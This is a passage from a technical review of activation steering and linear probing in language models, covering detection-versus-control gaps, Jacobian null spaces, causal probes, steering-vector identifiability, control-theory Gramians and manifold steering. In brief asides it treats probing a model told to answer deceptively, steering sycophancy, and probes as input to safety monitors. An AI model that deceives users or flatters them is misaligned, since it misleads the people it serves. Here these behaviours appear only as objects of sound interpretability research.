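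Prompting beat every vector, so the models could write about these concepts and the problem lay in the vectors. Bhalla and colleagues independently found that prompting worked better than interventions on four other small models, or versions of them. In their tests of simple concepts, editing activations through the unembedding matrix worked better than using probes or sparse autoencoders. Much of the later research has shifted from ranking methods to studying why particular directions fail.

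### Real and invented entities

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (June 2026), Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues report the most extreme gap between detection and control. They asked Gemma 2-2B-it, a 2-billion-parameter chat model, about 50 real entities and 50 invented ones, with questions on topics such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.000). Yet the model made up answers to about 70% of a larger set of questions about invented entities.

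Both directions are calculated from rows of the unembedding matrix, each of which points towards activations that favour one token. The detection direction is the average row for cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", minus the average row for confident ones, such as "Paris". The control direction is the average row for words that begin a refusal, such as "cannot", minus the average row for words that begin an answer, such as "Yes". The cosine between the two directions is 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. Random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of 0.02.

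The exact cosine depends on the choice of words. "It" counts as cautious in one list and compliant in the other, which lowers the cosine, while "I" and "The" play the same role in both lists and raise it. But a difference in means, which needs no word lists, also detects invented entities almost perfectly, and its cosine with the control direction is −0.06. When Galeone and colleagues added this difference to the activations, the model refused less often and made up more answers.

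"Failed control" in the title is a little too strong, because the hand-picked detection direction does give weak control. Adding it cut made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%, with no false refusals on 50 real questions.

There is good evidence that the late layers make little use of the detection signal. At layer 25, the model has a probability of about 99% of copying "Nor", the start of the invented name, and removing the activation's component along the detection direction barely changes that probability. The rest of the activation is typically about 12 times as large as that component. The probe may also be partly detecting information that merely correlates with whether a name is invented, since the length of the name's embedding vector identifies invented entities with 83% accuracy before any layer has run.

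For output format, by contrast, one vector worked for both detection and control. When asked for JSON, a structured data format, the model always wrapped it in the marks that set off a block of code. The researchers subtracted the unembedding row for those marks from the row for an opening brace. Adding the resulting vector removed the marks from every answer, and the same vector distinguished activations that led to marked and unmarked output. The cosine between the detecting and controlling directions was 1 by definition, because the researchers used the same vector for both. A difference-in-means vector for the same behaviour was nearly at a right angle to it.

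Galeone and colleagues then tried to bridge the gap for invented entities by rotating the detection direction towards the control direction:

d(θ) = cos θ · d_detect + sin θ · d_perp

Here d_perp is the part of the control direction at a right angle to the detection direction. When θ is 15 degrees, the vector's component along the detection direction is 97% of its length, and its component along d_perp is 26%. On a harder set of questions, adding this vector raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions, such as made-up treaties. The model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions.

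These are large gains over no steering, but they don't show that the rotation helped. On the 20 invented entities used to choose the angle, the model refused 85% of the time with the unrotated detection direction and 90% with the rotated one, a difference of one question. The harder test didn't include the unrotated direction.

Galeone and colleagues found that the cosine between a difference in means and a separately built control direction did not predict which behaviours could be steered. The cosine was close to chance for both format and invented entities, though only format was easy to steer. Across four models, the cosine for invented entities stayed between 0.12 and 0.20, while behaviour ranged from mostly making up answers to always refusing.

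Their two detectors both work almost perfectly but have a cosine of only 0.11 with each other, so there is also no single detection direction to measure from. They suggest testing instead whether the control direction can also detect the behaviour. It detects format well (an AUROC of about 1) and invented entities less well (about 0.7). With only two behaviours to compare, this is a hypothesis and not yet a usable test.

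### When a third factor explains the link

A reading can also correlate with a behaviour without influencing it. The property being read in *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) is whether a gambler's or investor's earlier gain or loss is still on paper or has been settled. People take different risks in the two cases, which economists call the realization effect.

Walsh and Barkett computed a direction in Gemma 3 4B as a difference in means from 756 matched pairs of prompts, and it separated the two cases on new prompts. On prompts one standard deviation higher along the direction, the model bet 84 Swiss francs more, on a scale from 1 to 1,000, but this difference shrank to 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for the topic, the amount of money and other features of the prompt. Within matched pairs, a bigger difference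 along the direction did not go with a bigger difference in the bet.

Steering had no consistent effect either. At every strength tested, the median change in the bet was zero, and the average bet rose slightly whether the steering was towards "settled" or towards "on paper". If the direction controlled the bet, reversing its sign should have reversed the effect.

The experiment didn't use a probe, so the result can't be due to nuisance variation tilting one. The most likely explanation is that this model's bets don't depend much on whether an outcome is settled, which would leave the vector little to control. Steering did slightly increase how often the model labelled a situation as settled, from 14% to about 20%, so the vector has some effect on the later layers.

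### Which parts of a probe matter to the output

Part of a direction can affect behaviour while the rest does not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was instructed to answer deceptively and then asked to label factual statements "True" or "False". The probe still distinguished true statements from false ones, with an AUROC of 0.98.

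They used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 entries. If entry i has direction dᵢ and strength fᵢ, the probe's score is approximately a sum over the entries:

w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …

One ranking ordered the entries by the size of w·dᵢ, each entry's alignment with the probe. Another was based on gradient estimates of how sensitive the choice between "True" and "False" was to each entry. Only 12 entries were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would give less than one.

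Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of entries from the activations. Removing entries that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of entries that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random entries flipped about 1%. But removing the entries aligned only with the probe changed the probe's score more than removing those high on both lists, so a researcher who judged an intervention by that score would have picked the wrong set.

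One reason is that alignment doesn't measure how active an entry is. An entry with an alignment of 0.9 and a strength of zero contributes nothing to the score, so removing it changes nothing. An entry with an alignment of 0.2 and a strength of 10 contributes 2. Removing 16 entries chosen by a method that took both alignment and strength into account flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 most aligned entries and 5.4% for the most gradient-sensitive ones.

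Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction did influence the model's answers. But the attempt to identify its influential parts from the probe's weights alone failed.

In one test, 86 of 90 flips were from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The intervention made the model output "False" more often, whether or not that was correct, so it did not control honesty. A count of flipped answers can therefore overstate how much control a researcher has.

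### Twenty-nine attempts at one correction

Steering sometimes fails more because of the kind of intervention than because of the direction. Liu (*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, 2026) tried to correct "overthinking" by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions. Liu sampled ten answers to each question and, if at least six were right, counted any wrong answer longer than 200 tokens as overthinking.

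A linear probe detected a real but weak difference between overthinking mistakes and other mistakes. It classified them with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing "other", and caught only 34% of the overthinking cases.

Liu tested 29 ways of adding vectors, varying the source of the vector, the number of layers and the strength. None reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 test questions. Steering changed 38 to 56% of the answers in three conditions that Liu examined closely, so the vectors were strong enough to have an effect. The same method also steered refusals, so the code worked. The probe's confidence on a question did not correlate with the effect of steering on it.

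The model seems to use whatever lies along the overthinking direction, since erasing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while erasing random directions made almost no difference on average. Most of this direction overlaps with a more general one that separates right answers from wrong ones. Liu suspects that the overthinking signal shares directions with the computation that solves the problem, so that steering disturbs both. Liu also says the direction itself may be necessary for correct reasoning.

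A simpler explanation for why no fixed vector worked is that correcting a medical answer means moving towards a different option for each question, which a single vector can't do. Refusal, by contrast, is roughly the same change whatever the request. Liu's one success fits this explanation, since it used a small nonlinear network that computed a different adjustment for each activation. It raised accuracy by 2.8 points (p = 0.025), but after so many other attempts, one result at that significance level is weak evidence.

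### Predicting a behaviour before it appears

A direction can also be a poor choice for steering because it was computed from the wrong point in the text. Researchers often compute steering vectors from finished answers that do or don't show a behaviour. But in a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, the behaviour may be determined long before it appears in the answer. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "detection features", which indicate that a behaviour is already in the text, from "prediction features", which indicate how likely it is to appear later.

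One study tested four open-weight reasoning models for six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). To measure how likely a behaviour was, the researchers cut a response off after each sentence, let the model finish it ten times and counted how often the behaviour occurred. Probes trained on activations from all the sentences predicted the more likely outcome with 64 to 91% accuracy. Probes trained only on the final answers were less accurate early in the reasoning but about as accurate by the end.

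Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent past and future behaviour differently. A probe that simply does worse on text unlike its training data would also produce their result, since answers and half-finished reasoning differ in many ways. In either case, a vector made from finished answers is a doubtful choice for influencing a decision the model has yet to make.

Their own method steers the model by choosing between sentences instead of adding a vector. The model writes several candidates for its next sentence, the probe scores each one, and the program keeps the candidate with the highest or lowest predicted chance of the behaviour. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this moved the rate of sycophancy from 70% down to 14% or up to 94%. Across the six behaviours in that model, it made the text less natural, as measured by perplexity, in one of 12 tests, while activation steering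 did so in nine. Activation steering was often stronger in two of the other models, but in gpt-oss-20b it ruined nearly all the output for three behaviours that the sentence-choosing method could still influence.

This shows that a probe can give control over a model's output, but not that it has found a control direction. The control comes from discarding candidate sentences, which leaves the model's computations unchanged. Selecting sentences this way works with any accurate predictor, even one based on information that the later layers never use. The text may stay fluent because the model writes every sentence without interference, but it has to write several versions of each one.

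### Whether reading comes first in training

If information can be present before the network uses it, a model might become readable early in training and steerable only later. Researchers can test this with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training.

In *Lagged Coupling* (September 2026), Xun examined eight checkpoints for each of six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. On four families of simple tasks, probes could read the target variable almost perfectly by step 1,000 of 143,000, with an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every model size. The models' own answers reflected the variable much later. For the largest model, the corresponding score rose from 0.52, near chance, to 0.91 at the end of training.

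Adding the probe's direction significantly improved answers in only one of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the largest model at step 8,000, and the improvement had disappeared by the next checkpoint. In 43 combinations, the effect was indistinguishable from that of random directions. In the other four, all from the first 2,000 steps, it pushed answers the wrong way. Xun found the same pattern in two OLMo-2 models but rated this replication "weak" under a rule set in advance.

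Representations hardly become causal in these results, although the title says they become readable "before they become causal". Steering never changed the answer score by more than 0.016, which is below the study's noise level for the two largest models. The experiment tested only additions along the probe's direction at a single place, the method that did badly in AxBench. A variable that is perfectly readable when the model can barely do the task may also be a property of the words in the prompt rather than an answer the model has worked out.

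In another study, steering did begin to work partway through pretraining. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, tested checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Crystal model after briefly training each one on dialogue. They found a vector for each of six emotions from contrasting scenarios, added it to ten layers at once, and had ChatGPT rate the emotion in the output. The anger vector had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through pretraining, when its effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable fairly early, while sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later and more weakly.

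The model could express anger when prompted before it could be steered to do so. According to She and colleagues, steering began to work as the emotions became easier to separate linearly. Before 48% of training, the anger vector looked like noise, and by 68% it matched the activations well in the higher layers. Readability and steerability therefore developed roughly together in this model, whereas in the Pythia models readability was present almost from the start and steerability hardly appeared.

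The two studies differ in their concepts, vectors, steering strength and measures of success, any of which could explain the disagreement. Neither found a case where steering worked before reading did, but they were very unlikely to, because both derived their steering vectors from the same activations they used for reading. If the examples can't be told apart in those activations, the vector is mostly noise. Testing whether a model can be steerable before it is readable would require finding control directions another way, such as training vectors directly on the desired output at each checkpoint. Liu cites a 2026 study by Nadaf that reports steerability without readability, so the order may not be fixed.

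## Which changes the later layers respond to

A steering vector changes behaviour only if the later layers turn it into a change in the output. For a small vector v, that change is approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian of the later layers. If Jv = 0, v lies in the null space of J, and adding it has no effect on the output to first order, even if a probe can read that direction accurately.

The Jacobian of the toy network from earlier, with outputs y₁ = h₁² and y₂ = h₁ + 0.1 h₂, has a nonzero null space at some activations but not others, and a large step within that null space can still change the outputs. At h = (0, 1), the Jacobian's rows are (0, 0) and (1, 0.1), so to first order a step of (0.1, −1) changes neither output. The true changes are 0.01 and 0. A step ten times as long, (1, −10), is also in the null space, but it changes y₁ by 1. At h = (2, 1), the rows are (4, 0) and (1,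 0.1), and every nonzero step changes at least one output to first order.

A vector can also change the logits a lot without changing the text, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output.

Neuroscientists have used the same idea to explain how a monkey can prepare a movement while holding still. Motor cortex is active well before the movement begins. In *Cortical activity in the null space*, Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014) found that during preparation, the changes in this activity cancel out in the combined signals that drive the muscles. They call such patterns "output-null" and the patterns that do change those signals "output-potent". Lebedev (2017), in a commentary also titled *Cortical activity in the null space*, objects that the model seems to contradict earlier results, and notes that preparatory activity was usually explained as a weak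 version of movement activity that stays below a threshold. According to the review *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024), output-null activity does not drive movement directly but is essential to the overall computation. Similarly, a direction in a language model may have no effect on the next token but still matter for later ones.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

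Shafran and Geva write the effect of a small steering step as a product of three factors. They represent a concept by the tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. The list r has a 1 for each of these tokens and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. If p is the list of next-token probabilities, the concept's probability is r·p.

Adding v to the activation changes the logits by roughly

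Δz ≈ Jv

The softmax then changes the probability of token i by roughly

Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ(Δzᵢ − m), where m = p₁Δz₁ + p₂Δz₂ + …

Here m is the average push on the logits, weighted by probability. A token gains probability only if its own push is above average, and the gain is proportional to the probability it already has. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives

r·Δp ≈ the sum of pᵢ rᵢ (Δzᵢ − m) over all tokens

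This sum is the covariance of r and Δz, with each token weighted by its probability. A covariance is always the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

change in concept probability ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

Capacity, σ(Jv), measures how unevenly the step pushes the logits. It is zero if v lies in the null space or raises every logit equally. Responsiveness, σ(r), equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the concept's current probability. It is largest when q is 0.5 and close to zero when the concept is very unlikely or almost certain. Alignment is the correlation, which is positive if the step favours the concept's tokens and negative if it favours others.

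Suppose there are three tokens with probabilities p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the concept is the second token, and v pushes the logits by (0, 1, 0). The average push is 0.2. Capacity is √(0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²) = 0.4, responsiveness is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, and alignment is 1. The predicted increase in the concept's probability is therefore 0.4 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.16, but the true increase is 0.205. The approximation is more accurate for small pushes. For a push a tenth as large, the prediction is 0.016 and the true increase is 0.0165.

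If v pushes the logits by (2, 1, 0) instead, the second token's logit rises as much as before, but the average push is 1.6. The predicted change in the second token's probability is 0.2 × (1 − 1.6) = −0.12. Alignment is about −0.45, and steering suppresses the concept even though it raises the concept's logit.

When the concept's probability is 0.001, a push on that token alone has an effect of 0.001 × 0.999, about 1/160 of the effect in the first example. Capacity and responsiveness measure different things, but they do not vary independently. Both fall from 0.4 to 0.032 here because capacity, like responsiveness, gives unlikely tokens little weight.

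The ratio of 1/160 applies only to small pushes. Raising a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.5 takes a push of 1.4 logits, while raising it from 0.001 to 0.5 takes 6.9, which is five times as much, not 160. Low responsiveness therefore doesn't rule out promoting a concept with a strong push, though a push this strong may ruin the text.

To include effects on later tokens, Shafran and Geva compute a separate Jacobian for each later position and add up the predicted changes. This covers directions that affect only later tokens, but the calculation holds fixed the intervening tokens, which real steering can change.

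### The three factors in real models

The product formula relies on an approximation, and the pattern in how its factors behave in practice was measured in four models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. For each of 50 concepts, Shafran and Geva had another language model write sentences that expressed the concept. They counted a token as belonging to the concept if it appeared in those sentences but never in a set of neutral ones. This rule is crude because an unrelated word can qualify by chance.

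They first checked that capacity predicts how much the output changes. Their measure of change was the KL divergence, which says how far one probability distribution is from another. For a step of size α along a direction of length one, the approximation predicts a KL divergence of

½ α² × capacity²

The approximation closely matched the observed values for 64 random directions and strengths from 0.3 to 128. But random directions have less capacity than vectors chosen for a concept, so the approximation may become inaccurate sooner along the vectors people use.

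Most of the capacity lies in a few directions. To count them, Shafran and Geva used the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the squared capacities along a suitable set of perpendicular directions (the eigenvectors of the matrix that gives squared capacity), the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Two equal values and any number of zeros give a count of 2. The median counts were 23 for Qwen, 25 for Gemma, 30 for Mistral and 47 for Llama, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. The count was lowest in early layers, at 8 to 13, and rose to between 37 and 97 in late layers.

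The other 99% of dimensions do not necessarily form a null space. If one direction has a squared capacity of 100 and a thousand others have 0.1 each, the participation ratio is about 4, but the thousand weak directions account for half of the total squared capacity.

Shafran and Geva tracked which tokens gained probability as they increased the steering strength. While the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%. Random directions gave the same pattern, so this limit seems to come from the context rather than the choice of vector. The figure is less striking given that 2.5% of a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens is 3,200 tokens, which normally hold nearly all the probability before steering. Stronger steering did promote less likely tokens in Llama and Mistral, but by then the text had deteriorated. In Gemma and Qwen,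 most of the gains stayed within the top 2.5% even at high strengths.

Alignment varied greatly with context. Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that would best promote a concept at each of many positions in neutral text. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept were nearly at right angles to one another, and in most of the models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 even in later layers. When they used the best direction from one context in another, it had less than 10% of the local best direction's alignment in early layers and at most 40% in later ones. The low cosines alone would not have shown this loss, because the vectors could have differed only along directions with no effect. A single vector might still work moderately well everywhere, since each of these directions was optimised for only one position.

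The position of the edit matters too. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the final position had the highest capacity, but a "green" vector had an alignment of only 0.14 there, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". Adding the vector at the earlier word had 3.2 times the predicted effect on the probability of the wrong answer, "green".

A larger test used 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. Compared with cases where all three factors were high, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. With low alignment, steering could suppress the concept, and when all three factors were low, steering had practically no effect. The formula predicts this pattern because it multiplies the three factors, and the test shows that the prediction holds for real steering steps.

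The factors can also help choose where to steer. At each new token, Shafran and Geva predicted the effect of adding the vector at each earlier position, then steered only the best quarter of positions. This beat steering a random quarter in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, with scores 44% higher on average. The method requires a new gradient calculation for every token the model generates.

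### Causal probes

If ordinary probes give weight to directions with little capacity, keeping them away from those directions should improve steering. Shafran and Geva averaged the capacity calculation over many contexts for each concept and layer, and kept the 128 directions with the most capacity, about 3% of the total. They then trained a linear probe and, after every training step, projected it back onto the space those directions span. They call the result a causal probe. (Researchers also average Jacobians over contexts to read activations, as in work on a shared workspace in the middle layers.)

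Causal probes steered better than ordinary ones in all four models. The steering score combines fluency with expression of the concept, and its median improvement was 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama. Most of the gain came from stronger expression of the concept. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%.

But causal probes often did no better than a difference in means, which takes much less compute because it needs no gradients. The difference-in-means directions had 26% more capacity than ordinary probes and 90% more than random directions. This helps explain why the difference in means steered better than the probe in AxBench, though a 26% gap probably doesn't fully explain a score more than twice as high.

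It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from limiting the probe's capacity. Confining a probe to any small, well-chosen set of directions might reduce the tilt that nuisance variation causes. Training probes on the 128 directions along which activations vary most would be a useful comparison, because it would limit the probe just as much without using the Jacobian.

The small loss in accuracy shows that nearly everything an ordinary probe uses to detect these 50 concepts is available within 3% of the dimensions, and the later layers are sensitive to those dimensions. At least for these concepts, the directions that carry readable information and those that influence the later layers overlap much more than the poor steering of ordinary probes would suggest.

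### How quickly the Jacobian changes

All of these calculations use a Jacobian from one activation, so they are more useful if the Jacobian changes slowly from one activation to the next. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) measured this one layer at a time in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. They computed 50 Jacobians for each layer of Gemma-2-2B and scored, from 0 to 1, how similar their directions of largest effect were. For unrelated inputs, the similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle. For prompts about a single topic, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers, where people usually steer.

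These results are more encouraging than Shafran and Geva's, but the two groups measured different things. Small differences within single layers can compound when a Jacobian covers all the remaining layers. Shafran and Geva also looked for the best direction for a specific concept. That direction can change even when the most sensitive directions stay much the same.

Skifstad and colleagues prove a bound on how far a steered run can stray from its intended path. The part of the bound that comes from treating a layer as linear is at most

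½ L × (distance from the point where they computed the Jacobian)²

where L measures how sharply the layer curves. Doubling the distance therefore quadruples the possible error. Errors from earlier layers carry forward, and they shrink only if the steering method corrects them fast enough.

The theorem is exact if L is a true upper limit, but Skifstad and colleagues estimated L from the largest value they saw in sample runs. The resulting bound held at every layer in ten test runs, though an unusual input could exceed it.

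### Whether behaviour can single out one steering vector

If many directions have little effect, many different vectors should steer a model in almost the same way. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) go further in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, arguing that for every steering vector, infinitely many others pointing in different directions have exactly the same effect to first order. If so, we cannot tell from successful steering which direction represents a concept.

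Their proof is short. If v₀ is in the null space, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

The same is true of v plus any multiple of v₀. The algebra is correct, but it requires a nonzero v₀. Because Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent only if they give the same outputs for all prompts, the same v₀ must also lie in the null space for every prompt.

There may be no nonzero vector v for which Jv = 0, where J is a language model's Jacobian. J typically has at least 50,000 rows and only a few thousand columns, so it can have full rank, which would rule out such a vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that the effective rank is usually much lower. But effective rank counts only the directions whose effect exceeds some cut-off, and the remaining directions can still have a weak effect.

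Some models have an exact null direction. GPT-2, for example, subtracts the average of the coordinates from the vector before each block and before the unembedding matrix, so adding the same number to every coordinate never changes the output, whatever the prompt or the size of the number. This makes the claim strictly true for GPT-2, but only because of one uninteresting direction. The Llama and Qwen models that Venkatesh and Kurapath tested rescale the vector without subtracting the average, so they don't have even this null direction.

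The proof also requires all prompts to share a null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume this, reasoning that the model's weights determine the null space. The weights determine the function, but its Jacobian also depends on the activation, as the toy network shows. Suppose the output responded to only 57 of 4,096 directions on any one prompt. If those directions were completely different each time, 72 prompts would cover the whole space and leave no shared null direction. The directions for real prompts do overlap, but Shafran and Geva's results suggest that the overlap is far from complete.

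Venkatesh and Kurapath collected activations from 200 prompts and counted the directions along which the activations varied by more than a small threshold, finding 57 to 63 in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen. They did not measure the Jacobian's null space, so the counts show where activations tend to lie, not which changes the later layers respond to. With one activation per prompt, the activations can vary along at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would count as null whatever the model did. They also report null fractions of 86 to 94%, but their own formula gives 93 to 99% from these counts. They acknowledge that they never checked whether the null space estimated from activations coincides with the Jacobian's.

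Their experiments on behaviour are also weak evidence. In the main test, they steered with v, steered again with v plus a random unit vector perpendicular to v, and used classifiers to score the text for traits such as formality and politeness. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. The average d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

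These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how much v changed the scores compared with no steering. The paper plots scores at different steering strengths but gives no Cohen's d for that comparison. If steering with v had an effect of only 0.2, a difference of 0.12 would be more than half of it. The length of v also matters. If v has length 5, adding a vector of length 1 turns it by only 11 degrees, so we would expect similar behaviour.

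Another test compared steering with the difference in means to steering with the direction of greatest variation in the activations. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine between the two vectors was −0.54, but the steered texts differed by a Cohen's d of only 0.19. Venkatesh and Kurapath see this as striking evidence that very different vectors can be equivalent. A simpler explanation is that neither vector changed sentiment much. It is hard to tell which explanation is right without a comparison to unsteered text.

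The logits are clearer evidence, and they count against the claim that the added vectors lie in the null space. In this test, the random perpendicular vector was as long as v, and adding it moved the logits 54 to 105% as far as adding v did. A vector in the null space would barely have moved them.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this movement was smaller than the distance between the logits under v and under an unrelated random vector of the same length. Geometry alone would produce that difference, because two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times that length apart. If the model were equally sensitive in all directions, the ratio of the movement to that distance would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. The five ratios for Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73.

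In a test across different kinds of prompts, Cohen's d between the supposedly equivalent vectors reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. This suggests that the perturbations affected the text, although a large change in the logits may mostly affect unlikely tokens. The paper attributes the difference to the classifiers' higher variance on these traits. But Cohen's d is the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation, so for a given gap, higher variance should make it smaller.

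There is good evidence for a weaker claim, that different vectors can have similar effects. Most directions have little capacity in any given context, so vectors that differ mainly along those directions should have similar effects when the steps are small. Braun and colleagues also found that vectors from seven prompt styles steered about equally well, even though some were nearly at right angles to each other. A successful steering experiment therefore does not show that its vector is the only one that would have worked, or that the vector is the model's own representation of the concept.

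This ambiguity applies only to behaviour. Someone who can read the activations at that layer can tell v from v + v₀, even if the output is identical. A direction with no effect on the output can still give a safety monitor useful information.

### Gramians

Control engineers have long asked similar questions about machines and electrical circuits. They use two matrices to answer them. The controllability Gramian measures how strongly inputs can move a system's internal state in each direction, and the observability Gramian measures how strongly each direction of the state affects the output.

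The control theory terms "observable" and "controllable" can mislead readers of interpretability research. A direction is observable if it affects the output, whether or not a probe can read it. A direction is controllable if inputs can move the state along it, which is closer to prompt-reachable than to steerable.

Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, applies the method to small feedforward networks. If B is the Jacobian of the hidden activations with respect to the input, and C is the Jacobian of the output with respect to the hidden activations, then near a given input

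controllability Gramian = BBᵀ, and observability Gramian = CᵀC

Shafran and Geva's squared capacity comes from a matrix that is nearly CᵀC but weights the logits by the tokens' probabilities. The Hankel singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of the two Gramians' product. They are large for patterns of activity that the input strongly drives and that strongly affect the output.

In Moon's network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, the largest Hankel singular value was 0.198 at one input and 0.060 at another, where the neurons responded less to small changes. Moon's version gives every neuron in the first hidden layer an observability of zero because C includes only direct connections to the output. Those neurons still affect the output through the second layer, so the scores don't reliably measure each neuron's contribution.

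Hankel singular values are a poor guide to steering because they combine how strongly the output depends on a direction with how strongly the input drives it. Suppose the input drives direction h₁ strongly (controllability 4) but the output depends on it weakly (observability 0.01), and h₂ has these two values reversed. Both directions have a Hankel singular value of 0.2. But someone who edits the activations directly doesn't need the input to drive them, and a small step along h₂ changes the output 20 times as much as the same step along h₁.

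In *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests*, Hamadouche and Hussain (2026) measure the two properties separately in image classifiers. They use the covariance of activations to find directions that the data excites, and output Jacobians to find directions that affect the classifier's predictions. They point out that a direction can have either property without the other. Venkatesh and Kurapath's covariance measurement therefore can't replace the Jacobian.

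Hamadouche and Hussain counted only the directions that scored well on both tests, and on that basis cut the total width of a digit classifier's hidden layers from 1,024 to 277. Accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 95.5%. Because they trained the smaller network from scratch, the result shows that a narrower network can do the task, but not that the original network made no use of its other directions.

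For a linear system whose rules don't change over time, these questions have exact answers. Such a system is completely observable if and only if a matrix built from its equations has full rank (*Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*, 2025). The same paper proposes a score for Mamba, a language model design that carries a fixed-size state from token to token, but this score only approximates a combination of controllability and observability. A trained Mamba-2 model's update rule changes with the input, so its Gramians have no exact formula. *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression* (2026) therefore estimates them from 4,096 tokens of text and calls the result an "empirical analogue" of the exact Gramian.

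## Concepts as curved shapes

Some concepts can't be captured by a single direction because their activations lie along a curve. An activation manifold is the curved path or surface on which the activations for a family of related inputs lie. A direction is a straight line, and a subspace is flat and contains every sum and multiple of its vectors. A circle lies within a two-dimensional subspace (a plane) but covers very little of it. A linear readout still works on a circle, but steering is harder because a straight step moves the activation off the circle.

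The best-known example is the days of the week, which GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent as points around a circle in calendar order. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports this finding and counts a feature as truly multi-dimensional only if no shift or rotation of the axes splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. A position on a circle meets this definition because each coordinate limits the other, whereas a feature made up of latitude and longitude might split.

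Suppose the circle has radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and each later day another 51.4 degrees around. Thursday is 154 degrees from Monday, at (−0.90, 0.43). The midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.05, 0.22), which is 0.22 from the centre and 0.81 from the nearest days. The midpoint of the arc is (0.22, 0.97), halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday.

A fixed steering vector also can't move every day forward by the same number of days, because that requires a rotation. For example, the step from Monday to Thursday is (−1.90, 0.43). Adding it to Tuesday should give Friday, but it gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is well outside the circle and closer in angle to Thursday than to Friday.

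### Steering along the curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering works better when it follows the curve. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32. They kept the 64 directions along which these activations varied most, averaged the activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve, the activation manifold, through the averages.

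They built a second curve, the behaviour manifold, from the model's output probabilities for the seven days and the combined probability of all other tokens. Before fitting the curve, they took the square root of each probability so that ordinary distance between points would correspond to the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. This curve is also a loop, because the model gives most of its leftover probability to the days next to its answer.

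The researchers then moved the activation from one day's average to another's in 50 steps, either along the activation manifold or in a straight line. At each step they compared the output distribution p with the nearest distribution q on the behaviour manifold:

distance = −log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

If p gives Tuesday a probability of 1 and q gives Tuesday and Wednesday 0.5 each, the distance is −log √0.5, or about 0.35. Adding up the distances along a path gives its total deviation from natural outputs. The table also shows how well distances between activations, measured along the curve or in a straight line, correlate with distances along the behaviour manifold.

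| Task | Correlation, curve | Correlation, straight line | Deviation, curve | Deviation, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

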